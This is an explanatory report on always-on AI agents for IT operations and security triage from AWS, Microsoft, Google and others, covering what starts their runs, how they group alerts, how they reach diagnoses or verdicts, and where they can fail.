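# Always-on background AI agents in operations and security work, 2024 to 2026

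## What these agents do, and three meanings of "always on"

An operations or security agent is a program that uses a language model to help keep an organisation's computer systems running and safe. The model chooses a next step, calls a tool such as a log search, reads the result and chooses again. The cloud providers Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft sell agents of this kind for investigating outages, and other companies sell them for sorting security warnings. The makers often call them "always on". Most of the documentation describes software that stays ready and starts a separate piece of work, called a run, when a particular event, called a trigger, occurs. The run then ends, so the model does not reason about the customer's systems continuously.

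### One outage and one login

Suppose that an online shop's checkout starts to fail at two in the morning. Monitoring software counts the failed requests every minute and sends a message, called an alert, when the count passes a limit that an engineer set months ago. Other alerts may follow, for a slow database or a growing queue of unpaid orders. They are all part of a single incident, meaning a disruption that someone has to resolve. That job falls to the engineer on call. Engineers take turns being on call, which means keeping a phone within reach at all hours and responding when it rings. This work is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping a running service available and fast.

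The engineer then mostly reads. In a typical case described on AWS's operations blog, a ticket arrives at 2 AM, and the engineer wakes up, pulls measurements from several dashboards, compares them with recent changes, forms a hypothesis, updates the ticket and tells colleagues. AWS says the investigation takes one to three hours, in a post that promotes its own agent as the remedy. Much depends on local knowledge, such as which measurement to check first and what a normal value looks like for this service. Some of that knowledge is in runbooks, which are instructions for handling a known kind of problem, and some is known only to senior staff. The engineer is looking for the root cause, the fault or change that explains the incident, such as a release that went out twenty minutes before the first alert. The remediation, the action that ends the incident, may then be a single command that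 restores the previous version.

Suppose that on the same night an employee's account logs in, after eleven wrong passwords, from a country where the employee has never worked. The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. An analyst triages the alert, which means deciding whether it matters, how urgent it is and whether it belongs to an incident already open. In the checkout example everyone agrees that something is wrong and the work is to find out why, but here the analyst first has to find out whether anything is wrong. The analyst checks whether the employee is travelling, whether the company issued the laptop, what the account opened after the login, and whether the same network address tried other accounts. The explanation may be a hotel network and a forgotten password. If it isn't, the analyst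 can lock the account or escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more authority or knowledge.

An agent can take over much of the reading and comparing in both cases. For the preview of AWS DevOps Agent, Sébastien Stormacq of AWS set up a small program that deliberately failed every time it ran. The errors set off an alarm in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. Stormacq started the investigation by hand, though customers can have alerts start one automatically. The agent examined metrics, logs and recent code changes, and correctly reported that someone was manually invoking a function with intentional errors. This was an easy case, with only one function and one planted fault.

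### Automation that already runs without end

Long before they had language models, operations teams depended on software that runs indefinitely. The monitoring rule in the checkout example is about as simple as such software gets. It compares a number with a limit every minute until someone removes the rule.

A controller also acts on the difference it finds. *Controllers*, from the developers of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines, explains the idea with a thermostat. The temperature someone sets is the desired state, the room's temperature is the current state, and the thermostat turns equipment on or off to bring the current state closer to the desired one. A Kubernetes controller does the same with, for instance, the number of copies of a program. If an engineer has asked for five and a machine failure leaves three, the controller requests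 two more. *Controllers* defines a control loop as a "non-terminating loop" and explains that the group of machines may never reach a stable state, which does not matter as long as the controllers keep running and can make useful changes.

Kubernetes also has an object called a Job, which carries out a task and then stops. The Job controller detects a new Job, has the system start the necessary programs, marks the Job as finished when they are done, and keeps checking for other Jobs. The controller's loop is endless, but it is simpler than the bounded task. The commercial agents from AWS and Microsoft are arranged in much the same way, with the language model running inside the task rather than the loop.

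Where the model sits matters because controllers and language models make decisions differently. Mark Fussell, a co-founder of the software company Diagrid, points out in *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question* (2026) that a developer writes a controller's logic in advance, so the controller cannot choose an action that nobody foresaw. A language model can, which is the point of using one, but it is less consistent. A thermostat can compare two numbers for ten years and apply the same rule every time, while a model that has to judge ten thousand times whether anything looks wrong will not always judge the same way.

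### Goals that finish and conditions that need maintaining

An agent asked to "find the cause of this alert" can stop once it has found a cause or run out of places to look. The goal "keep the service healthy" is never complete, because a service that is healthy at noon may be down at one.

A team can usually turn a condition of this sort into a series of goals that finish. To keep a website's security certificates valid, it can have an agent check every morning which ones expire within thirty days, though the agent won't be watching between checks. Microsoft recommends scheduling tasks daily or weekly instead of polling continuously in the billing documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates outages and does routine maintenance for customers of the Azure cloud. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) also advises new customers to start with one service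 and one problem that they can recognise and measure, rather than a broad "manage everything" goal. A past incident often makes the best test because the team already knows what a good answer looks like. Even after the first trial, a finished diagnosis is much easier to judge than a month of "managing everything", because a person can check the diagnosis against what happened.

The makers' vocabulary blurs the distinction. AWS (2026) describes its "frontier agents", the family that includes DevOps Agent, as "operating continuously until the job is done". "Continuously" suggests an endless process, but "until the job is done" means that the process ends. In the preview post, AWS wrote that such agents work for hours or days without constant intervention, which describes a long but finite run with little supervision.

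### Three meanings and four questions

"Always on" can mean that the service is always available. Such a standing service stays provisioned and ready to start runs, but may do nothing for weeks.

"Always on" can also mean that ordinary software continuously checks the systems against monitoring rules and starts the model only when a rule's condition is met.

"Always on" can also mean that the model itself reasons continuously, observing and deciding in a persistent loop with no end state. Someone who has just read about autonomous agents would most naturally understand the phrase this way.

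The three can look identical from the outside. An alert goes off, and a few minutes later a diagnosis appears in the team's chat channel. Readers can tell them apart by asking four questions.

| Question | Always available | Always watching | Always reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the work? | A person's request, a clock time or a message from other software | A monitoring rule whose condition holds | Nothing in particular; the model is already working |
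| What ends it? | A result, a limit or a person | The same for the model's run, while the rules go on checking | Only a person or a fault that stops the loop |
| What persists between runs? | Settings, and perhaps stored notes | The same, plus the rules and their recent readings | There is no "between"; the model's working record has to carry on |
| What happens when nothing is wrong? | No model work | Rules keep checking, with no model work | The model keeps reading and judging |

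One system can be both available and watching, and many are. The row on persistence needs the most care, because memory is easy to mistake for continuous operation. An agent can bring up Monday's outage on Tuesday by reading a saved file, without having run overnight. According to AWS's *What's new*, a user can resume a completed investigation with its full earlier context by sending it a message, and since September 2026 the agent has stored lessons from corrective feedback for later investigations. Neither feature requires the model to do anything in the meantime.

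Microsoft offers two versions of Azure SRE Agent, which both work in bounded sessions and runs but differ in what they keep afterwards. At its Ignite conference in 2026, the company introduced debugging sessions inside the web portal for Azure Container Apps, a service for running applications. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog page, a session starts on request and ends when the user is done. Microsoft then deletes the isolated environment in which it ran, and the only record is a transcript that the user can download. A customer who wants lasting context has to deploy the full agent.

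The row about quiet periods is not enough on its own to classify agents that run on a schedule. AWS lets customers build their own agents that run at set intervals, such as one that reports daily on the health of a database. That agent uses its model every day, whether or not the database has a problem. Judged by that row alone, it would look like a persistent loop, but it stops after each report.

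### What the makers' wording amounts to

Microsoft has described the Azure SRE Agent's operation in different ways. According to its 2025 documentation, *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)*, agents "continuously watch your resources for issues". *Announcing a flexible, predictable billing model for Azure SRE Agent* (Mayunk_Jain, 2025), published that August, describes an agent that runs continuously in the background, monitoring measurements and learning what normal behaviour looks like. The post later explains that the agent activates its "AI components" only when it detects an anomaly, a failure or a crossed threshold. Together, the post's two passages describe software that monitors continuously and a model that runs only after the software detects one of these events.

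Versions of Microsoft's price page differ on what the fixed hourly charge covers. In the Norwegian version, *Azure SRE Agent overview*, it covers an agent that "continuously monitors and learns in the background". In the main English version, *Azure SRE Agent pricing*, it covers keeping the agent "provisioned and available", although Microsoft still promises round-the-clock monitoring of production systems in the page's introduction. The wording on the Norwegian page is probably older, since that row of the table is in English and close to what Microsoft wrote in 2025.

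The billing documentation is the clearest of these texts. Microsoft calls the fixed charge "always-on flow" and states that it "doesn't mean the agent is actively processing work". Microsoft charges for work separately, as "active flow", based on how much text the model reads and writes. Active flow covers answers to questions, automated tasks and background operations, however they began. If a customer stops an agent, it can no longer monitor anything or answer prompts, but the always-on charge continues until the customer deletes the agent.

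In Mayunk_Jain's pricing example for a quiet month, the agent exists for 730 hours and works for twenty minutes, in four sessions that people started. In the heavy-load example, each agent handles two incidents a day, at about ten minutes each. Microsoft made up these examples to illustrate billing, so they are not measurements, but they show the pattern of use the company had in mind. One early customer complained under the post that the agent never picked up alerts set up in Azure Monitor, which made it "just a Prompt tool" that needed an engineer to operate it. Without a working trigger, an agent with an always-on charge did nothing until somebody typed a prompt. The cause may have been a configuration mistake or a gap in the preview.

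AWS has been more consistent. In the preview post, AWS called DevOps Agent "your always-on, autonomous on-call engineer", and the next sentence begins "When issues arise". The comparison is fair, since an on-call engineer also usually waits to be called. According to the release notice from the same day (AWS, 2025), the agent starts investigating the moment an alert comes in. For the general release, AWS (2026) changed the phrase to "always-available operations teammate", which is more exact, though it kept "always-on" in an article on its re:Post support site. Customers pay by the second for the time the agent spends on tasks, and AWS lists tickets, alarms and messages from other software among the possible triggers.

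The learning that AWS and Microsoft advertise need not involve a model that runs continuously. AWS's *Document history* mentions a separate learning agent, with its own triggers and history of past work, that refreshes the stored knowledge at set intervals. Microsoft says its agent builds a knowledge base from every interaction, which would make learning a by-product of the agent's runs.

By the four questions, both products are standing services that start bounded runs, and monitoring tools that the customer connects to them do much of the watching. This conclusion relies on the makers' own descriptions of triggers and charges, and a fixed fee could in principle cover some unmetered model work. But the two companies have little reason to understate how much their agents do.

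For a buyer, this means that these agents automatically investigate only problems that trigger an alert. In a testimonial published by AWS, United Airlines says that the monitoring product Dynatrace detects a problem and the agent then investigates it. At Zenchef, a restaurant software company, detection failed. According to AWS, customers ran into a problem during a company hackathon while the monitoring showed nothing significant. The agent did not detect the problem either, but it found a cause within half an hour after staff pasted in a description. AWS has published two versions of this story with different causes, a misconfigured access permission and a fault in new code, so the diagnosis is weak evidence. A model that was always reasoning might have caught the problem unprompted, but this agent was only available to investigate when asked.

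These products are recent. In 2024 the field was mainly chat assistants, such as Microsoft's Copilot for Security, which went on general sale that April, and research on finding root causes, such as the system for ranking suspect code changes that Meta's engineers described in June. Microsoft announced the Azure SRE Agent in preview at its Build conference in May 2025 and began charging for it on 1 September. AWS released DevOps Agent in preview on 2 December 2025. Both became generally available in March 2026, Microsoft's on the 10th (Mayunk_Jain, 2026, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*) and AWS's on the 31st. By August Microsoft reported that more than 3,000 of its internal services used its agent. By early December AWS had renamed its product AWS Ops Agent and extended it to reviewing code changes before they go live.

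## Incident response: from alert to diagnosis

Before an agent can investigate the checkout alert, software has to carry it from the monitoring system to the agent. AWS DevOps Agent then works out a cause and a plan, and leaves the repair to a person. Azure SRE Agent can also make the repair if its settings allow. With both products, a lot depends on the first minute or so, when software determines whether the alert should start an investigation or belongs to one already under way.

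### How an alert reaches AWS DevOps Agent

The agent's user guide lists three ways to start an investigation (AWS, 2026). Customers can connect a ticketing system such as ServiceNow, so that tickets start investigations automatically. They can also set up a webhook, a web address that accepts messages from other software. Alarms from Grafana, a dashboard tool, and incidents from PagerDuty, a service that phones the engineer on call, can arrive this way. Finally, a person can start an investigation by hand, by describing the problem or picking a ready-made starting point such as the latest alarm or a spike in errors.

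An automatic alert can pass through several services before it reaches the agent. In a set-up from AWS re:Post, CloudWatch raises an alarm and sends an event to EventBridge, a service that passes events between programs. An EventBridge rule matches the event and runs a small function, which sends the agent a request to create a high-priority investigation. CloudWatch detects the problem, and the language model starts work only after that request.

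### Linking an alert to an investigation

AWS DevOps Agent begins with triage, so that alerts from a single fault don't each start an investigation and give the engineer on call several partial answers to the same question. According to AWS, the agent compares each alert, within seconds of its arrival, with the active investigations in a look-back window, typically 20 minutes long. It checks whether the affected components are similar, whether they are in the same geographic region and how close together in time the alerts are.

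The agent then either schedules a new, independent investigation ("Proceed") or attaches the alert to an existing one ("Linked"). When it links an alert, it sends the existing investigation a steering message with the details of the new alert and the reasons for connecting the two. The agent's web app marks the alert as linked and shows the reasoning, and the same explanation goes to the ticketing system and the team's Slack channel.

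An operator who disagrees can unlink the alert, which then gets its own investigation. A team that keeps seeing the same mistake can write rules about which alerts belong together and attach them to the triage stage as a "skill", AWS's term for a set of instructions the agent can load.

### From evidence to a mitigation plan

The agent first identifies what is affected and what changed recently. It already has a map of the customer's resources and their dependencies, and it follows the connections outward from the failing part. It collects measurements and a healthy baseline to compare them with, so it can spot abnormal values as well as high ones. It also gathers logs, traces (records of a request's path from one service to the next) and configuration settings. It then puts releases, configuration changes and alarms on a timeline.

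The agent forms several hypotheses at once from this material. One may come from a similar past failure, another from a metric that jumped after weeks of stability, and another from a release shortly before the incident. The agent looks for evidence for and against each one. AWS presents this as a remedy for confirmation bias, the habit of forming a theory, finding one fact that fits and looking no further.

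AWS illustrates the method with a checkout service that slows down at peak times. The agent considers three possible causes: a configuration change 20 minutes earlier, a slow payment gateway, and a nearly full connection pool. The pool is the limited set of database connections that the service's requests share. The configuration change affected only how much detail the logs record, so the agent rules it out. The gateway is slow, but it slowed down after the checkout did, so the agent treats it as a symptom. The pool is 94% full, the timing matches exactly and no evidence contradicts it, so the agent names the pool as the root cause.

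The two eliminations are convincing because each depends on a fact that an engineer can check in a minute. The last step, blaming the connection pool, is weaker. Slow database queries hold their connections for longer and can fill the pool, so a full pool can itself be a symptom. Ruling out two candidates also proves little unless the real cause was among the three considered. AWS says that the agent flags ambiguity when the evidence is inconclusive, and that it labels findings as "root cause", "cause" or "hypothesis" according to how they connect to the incident. Even when the agent labels the connection pool as the "root cause", an engineer should still check what filled it.

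The investigation ends in a mitigation plan with step-by-step procedures, checks to make before changing anything, criteria for judging whether the fix worked, and instructions for reversing it. According to AWS, the agent does not carry out the plan and can write only tickets and support cases. While investigating, it posts its findings as comments on the original ticket, and an engineer can redirect it in plain language, for example by asking it to focus on the payment service's logs. If the customer's support plan allows it, the engineer can also open a case with AWS Support from the same screen and include the investigation's log.

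### Filters and merging in Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent has a scanner that checks Azure Monitor for new alerts every 60 seconds, so nobody has to send them to the agent (Suri, 2026, *Azure Monitor in Azure SRE Agent*). Alert rules have already detected the problems by then, and nothing in Suri's account suggests that the scanner uses a language model.

The scanner compares each alert with the customer's response plans, each of which consists of a filter and an instruction. The filter can select incidents by severity, affected service, type and words in the title. Microsoft also lets customers exclude Azure Monitor alerts whose titles contain certain words. The instruction specifies which custom agent should handle the incident and how freely it may act. In one of Microsoft's examples, serious incidents on a company's web gateway go to an agent with knowledge of the release history, while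 the most serious database incidents go to one that specialises in databases.

When an alert matches a plan, the agent acknowledges it, which tells other people and programs that someone is dealing with it. The agent then queries the monitoring tools, compares the alert's timing with recent releases if the customer has connected release data, and searches its memory for similar incidents. It forms hypotheses and checks each against the evidence. According to Microsoft's *Automate Incident Response*, the agent then fixes the problem, proposes a fix or escalates, depending on its settings.

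In paging tools such as PagerDuty, acknowledging an alert normally stops the calls to the engineer. Microsoft lists uninterrupted sleep among the benefits, but if the agent acknowledges an alert and then gets stuck, the outage may go on with nobody awake. Teams should check for this before they rely on the agent, and can guard against it by having the paging tool call a person anyway if the incident is still open after, say, fifteen minutes.

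Suri tested the whole sequence on a small journal application by giving it the wrong password for Redis, a data store. An alert rule searched the logs for Redis errors every five minutes. The agent found the password error in the logs, fetched the correct password, updated the application's settings and restarted it before anyone had opened the investigation. As in Stormacq's test of the AWS agent, staff had planted the fault, and here the error message (WRONGPASS) nearly stated the cause.

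The alert fired seven times in about half an hour, but the agent opened only one investigation because it merges alerts from the same rule. If a rule fires again while its investigation is still active and less than seven days old, the agent adds the new alert to that investigation without notifying anyone. If someone has closed the investigation, the agent starts a new one. An alert from a different rule always gets its own investigation.

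When the auto-resolve setting is on, Azure Monitor marks an alert as resolved once the measured condition clears, and the next firing can then start a new investigation. Suri recommends turning it off for problems that last until someone fixes them, such as a wrong password, and on for those that pass without help, such as a brief traffic spike. The advice is sensible, but Suri's demonstration does not isolate the effect of auto-resolve. Suri turned the setting on, broke Redis twice and got two investigations, but the staff had closed all seven alerts by hand in between. By Suri's description of the merging rule, closing the first investigation would have been enough to produce a second one.

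### Designs from Google and Datadog

Google has built agents for its own SRE teams. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Alert, which intercepts an alert before it reaches a person. It has about two minutes to collect recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, which it attaches to the alert with links to the source data. It cannot change anything. The limit is short because nobody is fixing the problem while the agent gathers context, a trade-off that applies to every agent of this kind.

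A second Google system, AI Operator, responds first to production alerts. It runs several investigations in parallel, chooses a mitigation and, for minor incidents, carries it out without waiting for approval. It then waits for a set period and checks whether the alert has cleared. If it hasn't, AI Operator investigates again and looks for a different mitigation. When it cannot find a root cause, or the case falls outside its safe limits, it passes the incident to an engineer with the full history of what it tried.

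This gives AI Operator a test of its own diagnosis, which the AWS agent lacks. The test is imperfect because an alert can clear for other reasons. For example, the number of failed checkouts may fall below the limit at three in the morning because fewer people are shopping.

Both Google systems start work after other monitoring has raised an alert. Google also uses language models to detect outages, in a system called Detectr. It reads social media posts, support requests and forum messages, discards the irrelevant ones, groups the rest into possible outages, filters out noisy groups and writes a structured report for the responsible team. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that Detectr was the main source of escalation for many outages, and that earlier detection cut the outages' impact on customers by hundreds of hours in total. They do not say how many of its reports were false alarms.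 Detectr can detect an outage only after some customers have complained.

Malesevic and Heiser, in a shorter article also called *AI in SRE*, describe another approach to detection. Agents collect measurements and feed them to a forecasting model such as Google's TimesFM, which raises an alert when a service departs from its usual behaviour, even if it has not crossed a fixed limit. Another agent groups the alerts and adds context, and automated handlers deal with the ones they can. Here a model does the detecting, but it predicts numbers and does not reason in words. The white paper, which they also co-wrote, is more sceptical. It warns that a statistical anomaly often has no effect on users, and that a new feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a failure.

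Bits AI SRE, an agent that works on top of Datadog's monitoring software, starts an investigation when a Datadog monitor sends an alert. According to Tai, in *Introducing Bits AI SRE, your AI on-call teammate*, the agent reads the alert, any linked runbook and its past investigations of the same monitor, then tests several hypotheses. It marks each as validated, invalidated or inconclusive. The "inconclusive" label helps the engineer who takes over distinguish what the agent could not settle from what it ruled out. When the product went on general sale, Datadog was still previewing a way to start an investigation from a latency graph or from a finding by Watchdog, its anomaly detector. Tai writes that Datadog added this option because not every issue triggers an alert.

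### Five alerts from two faults

Grouping is easiest to judge with an example. Suppose the online shop releases a new checkout version at 1:40 that doesn't return database connections after using them. Shortly after two, an unrelated security certificate expires, and the shop's search service stops accepting requests. Five alerts arrive within 12 minutes.

| Time | Alert | Actual fault | Correct triage decision |
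|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Checkout requests failing | Checkout release | Proceed: checkout investigation |
| 2:03 | Database connections near their limit | Checkout release | Linked to the checkout investigation |
| 2:05 | Search requests failing | Expired certificate | Proceed: search investigation |
| 2:08 | Queue of unpaid orders growing | Checkout release | Linked to the checkout investigation |
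| 2:12 | Search health check failing | Expired certificate | Linked to the search investigation |

When the alerts are grouped correctly, AWS DevOps Agent runs two investigations. One traces its problem to the release and the other to the certificate, so the engineer can roll back the release and renew the certificate at the same time.

A wrong merge would begin at 2:05, when the search alert arrives five minutes after the checkout alert. Both alerts come from the same region and both services belong to the same shop, so the agent links them. At 2:12 it links the health check too. The merged investigation now covers five alerts, and the faulty release explains three of them well. If the agent reports the release as the root cause of all five, the engineer rolls it back and checkout recovers, but search stays down and nobody has checked the certificate.

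The engineer has two chances to notice the mistaken link, first when reading the explanation in the ticket and in Slack. If the explanation mentions only the time and the region, and no dependency between search and the checkout database, the link is a guess. The second chance comes after the rollback, when the search alerts persist. The engineer can then open the investigation's list of linked incidents and unlink the search request alert, which gets its own investigation. AWS says that an unlinked incident becomes independent, so unlinking the health check as well could start a third investigation into the same certificate. It may be simpler to leave the health check linked and mention it in the new search investigation's chat.

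A wrong split is less dangerous but wastes time and money. If the agent treats the growing queue of unpaid orders as a separate problem at 2:08, it investigates the release twice, and the results may conflict: one may trace the problem to the release and the other to a slow queue worker. The engineer would notice two open investigations that cite the same database or the same minute. AWS's triage instructions explain how to unlink incidents by hand but not how to link them, so the practical remedy is to follow the better investigation and add a correlation rule that groups order-queue alerts with checkout alerts. The look-back window can also cause splits. If the queue took 40 minutes to trigger its alert, the checkout investigation might fall outside the window and be left out of the agent's comparison.

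Azure SRE Agent would instead open five investigations that night, provided that its response plans cover all five alerts. The alerts come from five different rules, and the agent doesn't merge alerts across rules, however similar they are. It may well find the same release in three of the investigations, but the engineer would have to connect them.

Merging alerts by rule can also combine separate faults into one investigation. If Monday's checkout investigation is still open on Wednesday, when a full disk causes new checkout errors, the same rule fires and the agent adds the alert to Monday's investigation. An operator could spot this from a rising alert count on an investigation whose fault somebody has already fixed. Closing that investigation lets the rule's next alert start a new one.

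Suri advises writing alert rules for categories of failure instead of individual components, so that investigations don't overlap. This helps, but one fault can still fall into several categories. The Redis demonstration had separate rules for Redis errors, failed web requests and unhealthy programs, and a wrong password could plausibly set off all three. The response plan covered only alerts at the Redis rule's severity level, which probably kept the other two rules from triggering separate investigations.

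### When no investigation starts

When an agent posts nothing in the team's chat channel, the team can't tell from that alone whether the agent has nothing to do or a fault is keeping alerts from reaching it.

If no alert rule fires, the agent doesn't start investigating on its own. AWS re:Post gives the example of a network that loses some of its traffic. The application retries, some requests get through by another path, and nobody notices until the problem grows. AWS re:Post recommends an alarm on the number of timeouts to trigger the agent, but this requires someone to have thought of timeouts beforehand. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that teams tend to add alert rules in reaction to failures they already know about. A new kind of failure is therefore the least likely to reach the agent, even though an investigator that can reason would be most useful for that kind. At Zenchef,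 where the monitoring showed nothing significant, a person had to start the investigation.

The best check is to break something on purpose in a test environment, as Suri did, and see whether an investigation appears. AWS's user guide includes two such tests, one that overloads a server's processor and one that makes a small program fail. Such a test covers the alert rule and every step after it, but only for the fault the team chose.

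A filter can also exclude an alert that did fire. When a customer first connects an incident source to Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft creates a "quickstart" response plan that covers every service but, for Azure Monitor, only the highest-priority alerts. A low-severity warning half an hour before an outage would not trigger the agent unless the customer had added a plan for it. A plan that looks for "CPU spike" in the title stops working if a colleague renames the alert to "High processor load". A plan turned off for maintenance stays off until someone turns it back on.

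Problems can also arise when an incident matches more than one plan. The quickstart plan keeps running alongside the customer's own plans, and Microsoft warns that incidents may then go to the wrong custom agent or be processed twice. Microsoft's solution is to delete the quickstart plan. A team should first check that its own plans cover every service, because the quickstart plan may be the only one that catches a serious incident on a service the team overlooked.

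AWS customers can make the same kind of mistake in their ticketing system. With the ServiceNow set-up in the user guide, investigations start for incidents with a particular value in the "caller" field, so a ticket with a different caller may never reach the agent. The guide also has an example of dividing incidents between two separately configured agent spaces, A and B. In the example's introduction, AWS incidents reported by Dynatrace go to space A, but the instructions that follow assign them to space B. The introduction's two conditions also overlap, because space B is meant to receive AWS incidents from any source. A customer who followed the example closely could easily send an incident to the wrong space or to both.

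Monitoring software can send an alert to AWS DevOps Agent through a webhook and get back a status code of 200, which normally means success, even though no investigation starts. The code confirms only that the sender passed authentication and that the message is in a queue. According to AWS's *Invoking DevOps Agent through Webhook*, the agent may not investigate if the message has the wrong format or looks like a duplicate of an earlier one. If an investigation appears and is cancelled at once, the customer has most likely reached the monthly limit.

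Duplicates can mislead someone who is testing the connection. AWS tells customers to use a new timestamp and a new incident number each time, but one of its sample programs always sends the number "incident-123". An engineer who runs it twice may see an investigation the first time and only a 200 response the second, and conclude that the connection has become unreliable.

A test message can also succeed where real alerts fail, so only a real alert from the monitoring tool tests the connection. AWS re:Post's *How to resolve 400 Bad Request when sending Grafana alert webhooks* covers cases where a hand-written test starts an investigation but every alert from Grafana returns an error. Grafana's standard message isn't in the format the agent expects, so the customer has to create a template in Grafana that rearranges it. The general troubleshooting advice could mislead these customers, because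 it attributes most errors of this type to authentication or message headers.

AWS provides records that expose these failures. The agent can log each incoming event, each dropped event and the reason, and each webhook message that does not fit the expected format. AWS delivers these logs only after the customer chooses a destination for them. The agent also sends an event to EventBridge whenever it creates, links, cancels or completes an investigation, or when one fails or times out. A team can compare these events with its alerts once a day and look into any alert that has neither its own investigation nor a link to another.

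Azure SRE Agent also needs permission to read monitoring data in each of the customer's Azure subscriptions, according to Suri's instructions. Without it, the scanner can't find any alerts, which may be why the early customer's agent never picked up anything from Azure Monitor.

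## Security operations: from alert, report or code change to verdict

The engineer handling the checkout outage knows it is over when customers can pay again. The analyst investigating the suspicious login has no such signal, because an intruder may stay quiet for weeks, and normal activity after the login could come from either a traveller or an intruder. A security agent therefore has to produce a verdict, a judgement on whether the activity behind an alert was malicious, and an analyst needs to see the evidence for it.

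### From an alert to a verdict

Google sells a triage agent inside Google Security Operations, a product that collects an organisation's security logs and raises alerts. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the agent first reads the alert's details and stops there if it classifies the alert as low risk. Otherwise, it looks up network addresses and files in Google's databases of known threats, checks when each one first appeared in the customer's systems, searches the logs for connected activity and reconstructs which program started which. It then plans more searches to fill any gaps it finds. Finally, it gives a verdict of true positive (a real threat) or false positive (a false alarm), with a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps.

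An agent would need the same records as a human analyst to assess the login after eleven wrong passwords. A new rule that forwards the employee's mail to an outside address would be a bad sign.

After the verdict, an agent can close the alert, escalate it or contain the threat. According to Microsoft, its Security Alert Triage Agent, part of Security Copilot, resolves alerts it judges to be false alarms. It marks real threats as true positives and leaves the incident open for an analyst. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* describes how customers can use a Google agent's verdict and confidence score to steer a playbook, a stored sequence of response steps. In an example from Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases*, the playbook pauses for a person to decide whether to escalate the case or close it. Dropzone AI, an independent company, lets customers have its agent contain threats, for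 example by disabling an account that an attacker has just created. The company advertises containment within 20 minutes of the alert.

An investigation can remain unfinished after an agent closes the alert, so a maker's advertised count of closed alerts doesn't show how many investigations were completed. When Microsoft's agent confirms a threat, its run ends, but somebody still has to find out what the intruder read, which other accounts are affected and how to keep the intruder out. An agent can also close an alert after examining too little evidence. Suppose the login raises one alert and the forwarding rule raises another half an hour later. The agent might find a harmless explanation for each if it looked at them separately, because only the two together suggest a stolen account.

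A false-positive verdict also needs a closer look, because finding no sign of an attack is much weaker than finding evidence that the activity was legitimate. If the agent finds that the employee flew to the country the login came from yesterday and used a company laptop with a physical security key, it has evidence that the login was legitimate. If it only finds no suspicious activity after the login, the account may be safe, or the relevant records may be missing. Google bases the confidence level on the alert and the data available to the investigation, so even a high-confidence verdict doesn't account for activity in a mail system whose logs the customer never connected.

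An agent can also miss evidence that appears after it starts investigating. By default, Google's agent waits five minutes after an alert for related events to arrive, and customers can extend the wait to 20 minutes. If the intruder logs in at 2:00 and sets up the forwarding rule at 2:30, even the longer wait is too short. An analyst who reads "no sign of compromise" should therefore check which logs the agent searched and up to what time.

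### What starts the security agents

Google Cloud called its triage agent an "always-on investigation agent" in a 2025 announcement. Microsoft described its phishing agent more precisely, saying that it runs in the background and triggers whenever a user reports a suspicious email. The table also includes Microsoft's agent for reviewing sign-in rules, described in *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, and a phishing agent from Stellar Cyber, an independent company, described in *Auto-Triage Management*.

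| Agent | What starts a run | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, alert triage | A new alert of a supported type, such as a user's report of a phishing email | Skips alerts that another rule has already resolved |
| Microsoft, conditional access | A 24-hour schedule, an administrator or, in preview, a change to an active policy | Four or six hours between runs that policy changes start |
| Google, alert triage | A new alert from a supported type of log, or an analyst | 20 minutes per run, plus a cap on volume |
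| Stellar Cyber, phishing triage | An email that a user reports | Early-access customers on the cloud-hosted version only |

All four agents do narrowly defined work. Microsoft's triage agent was originally called the Phishing Triage Agent, and reported emails are still the only alerts it handles outside preview. It starts when an employee reports an email using the button in Outlook and Microsoft Defender creates an alert. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails are false positives, which the agent resolves without an analyst. Few people will read these verdicts, including any that clear a real phishing email by mistake.

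Defender also has a built-in rule that automatically resolves these reports. The agent doesn't triage resolved alerts, so it gets no work if a customer leaves the rule on, much like an Azure SRE Agent whose filters exclude every alert. In preview, the agent covers only three identity alerts: a password spray (an attacker trying common passwords on many accounts), an account compromised after such an attack, and a suspicious inbox rule. Eleven wrong passwords on one account might not trigger any of these alerts.

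The Conditional Access Optimization Agent reviews sign-in policies rather than alerts. These policies decide who may sign in, from which devices and with what proof of identity, and the agent looks for gaps, such as new employees whom no policy covers. It runs once a day. A preview feature also checks every five minutes whether anyone has changed an active policy or turned one on, which can trigger an extra run. Microsoft gives the minimum gap between these extra runs as six hours in one paragraph and four hours in another.

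In the worked example, the agent waits four hours between runs. An administrator changes a policy at minute 0 and the agent runs at minute 5. Further changes at minutes 6 and 12 wait until the four hours are up. If the change at minute 6 accidentally let everyone sign in without a second proof of identity, the agent would not review it for almost four hours, although the software detected the change within minutes. By default, the agent only makes suggestions. An administrator can allow it to create policies in report-only mode, which records what a policy would have done without enforcing it.

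Google limits how many investigations its agent can run, although each takes 60 seconds on average. *Triage and respond to cases* gives a typical quota of about ten an hour for each customer environment, for example five that start automatically and five that analysts start. Alerts above the limit are not queued, so the agent never gets to them unless an analyst starts a run by hand. Five automatic runs an hour is at most 120 a day, and only if alerts arrive evenly. If an attack raised 40 alerts in an hour, the agent would automatically investigate five and leave 35.

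That quota may be out of date, because Google now meters the work in Security Tokens. According to Google Cloud's *Google SecOps Agentic SOC Security Tokens pricing and billing*, customers on the higher subscription tiers receive 10, 20 or 60 million tokens a day, depending on the size of their contract. When a customer without paid tokens uses up the allowance, runs in progress finish and no new ones start until midnight UTC. Google also limits each agent's consumption to stop runaway loops. It does not convert the allowance into a number of alerts, because some investigations need far more tokens than others. New customers get 90 days to measure their use. Customers can also restrict automatic runs to chosen detection rules or log types, so that minor alerts early in the day don't use up the tokens needed for serious ones later.

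### Five agents in a 5G core

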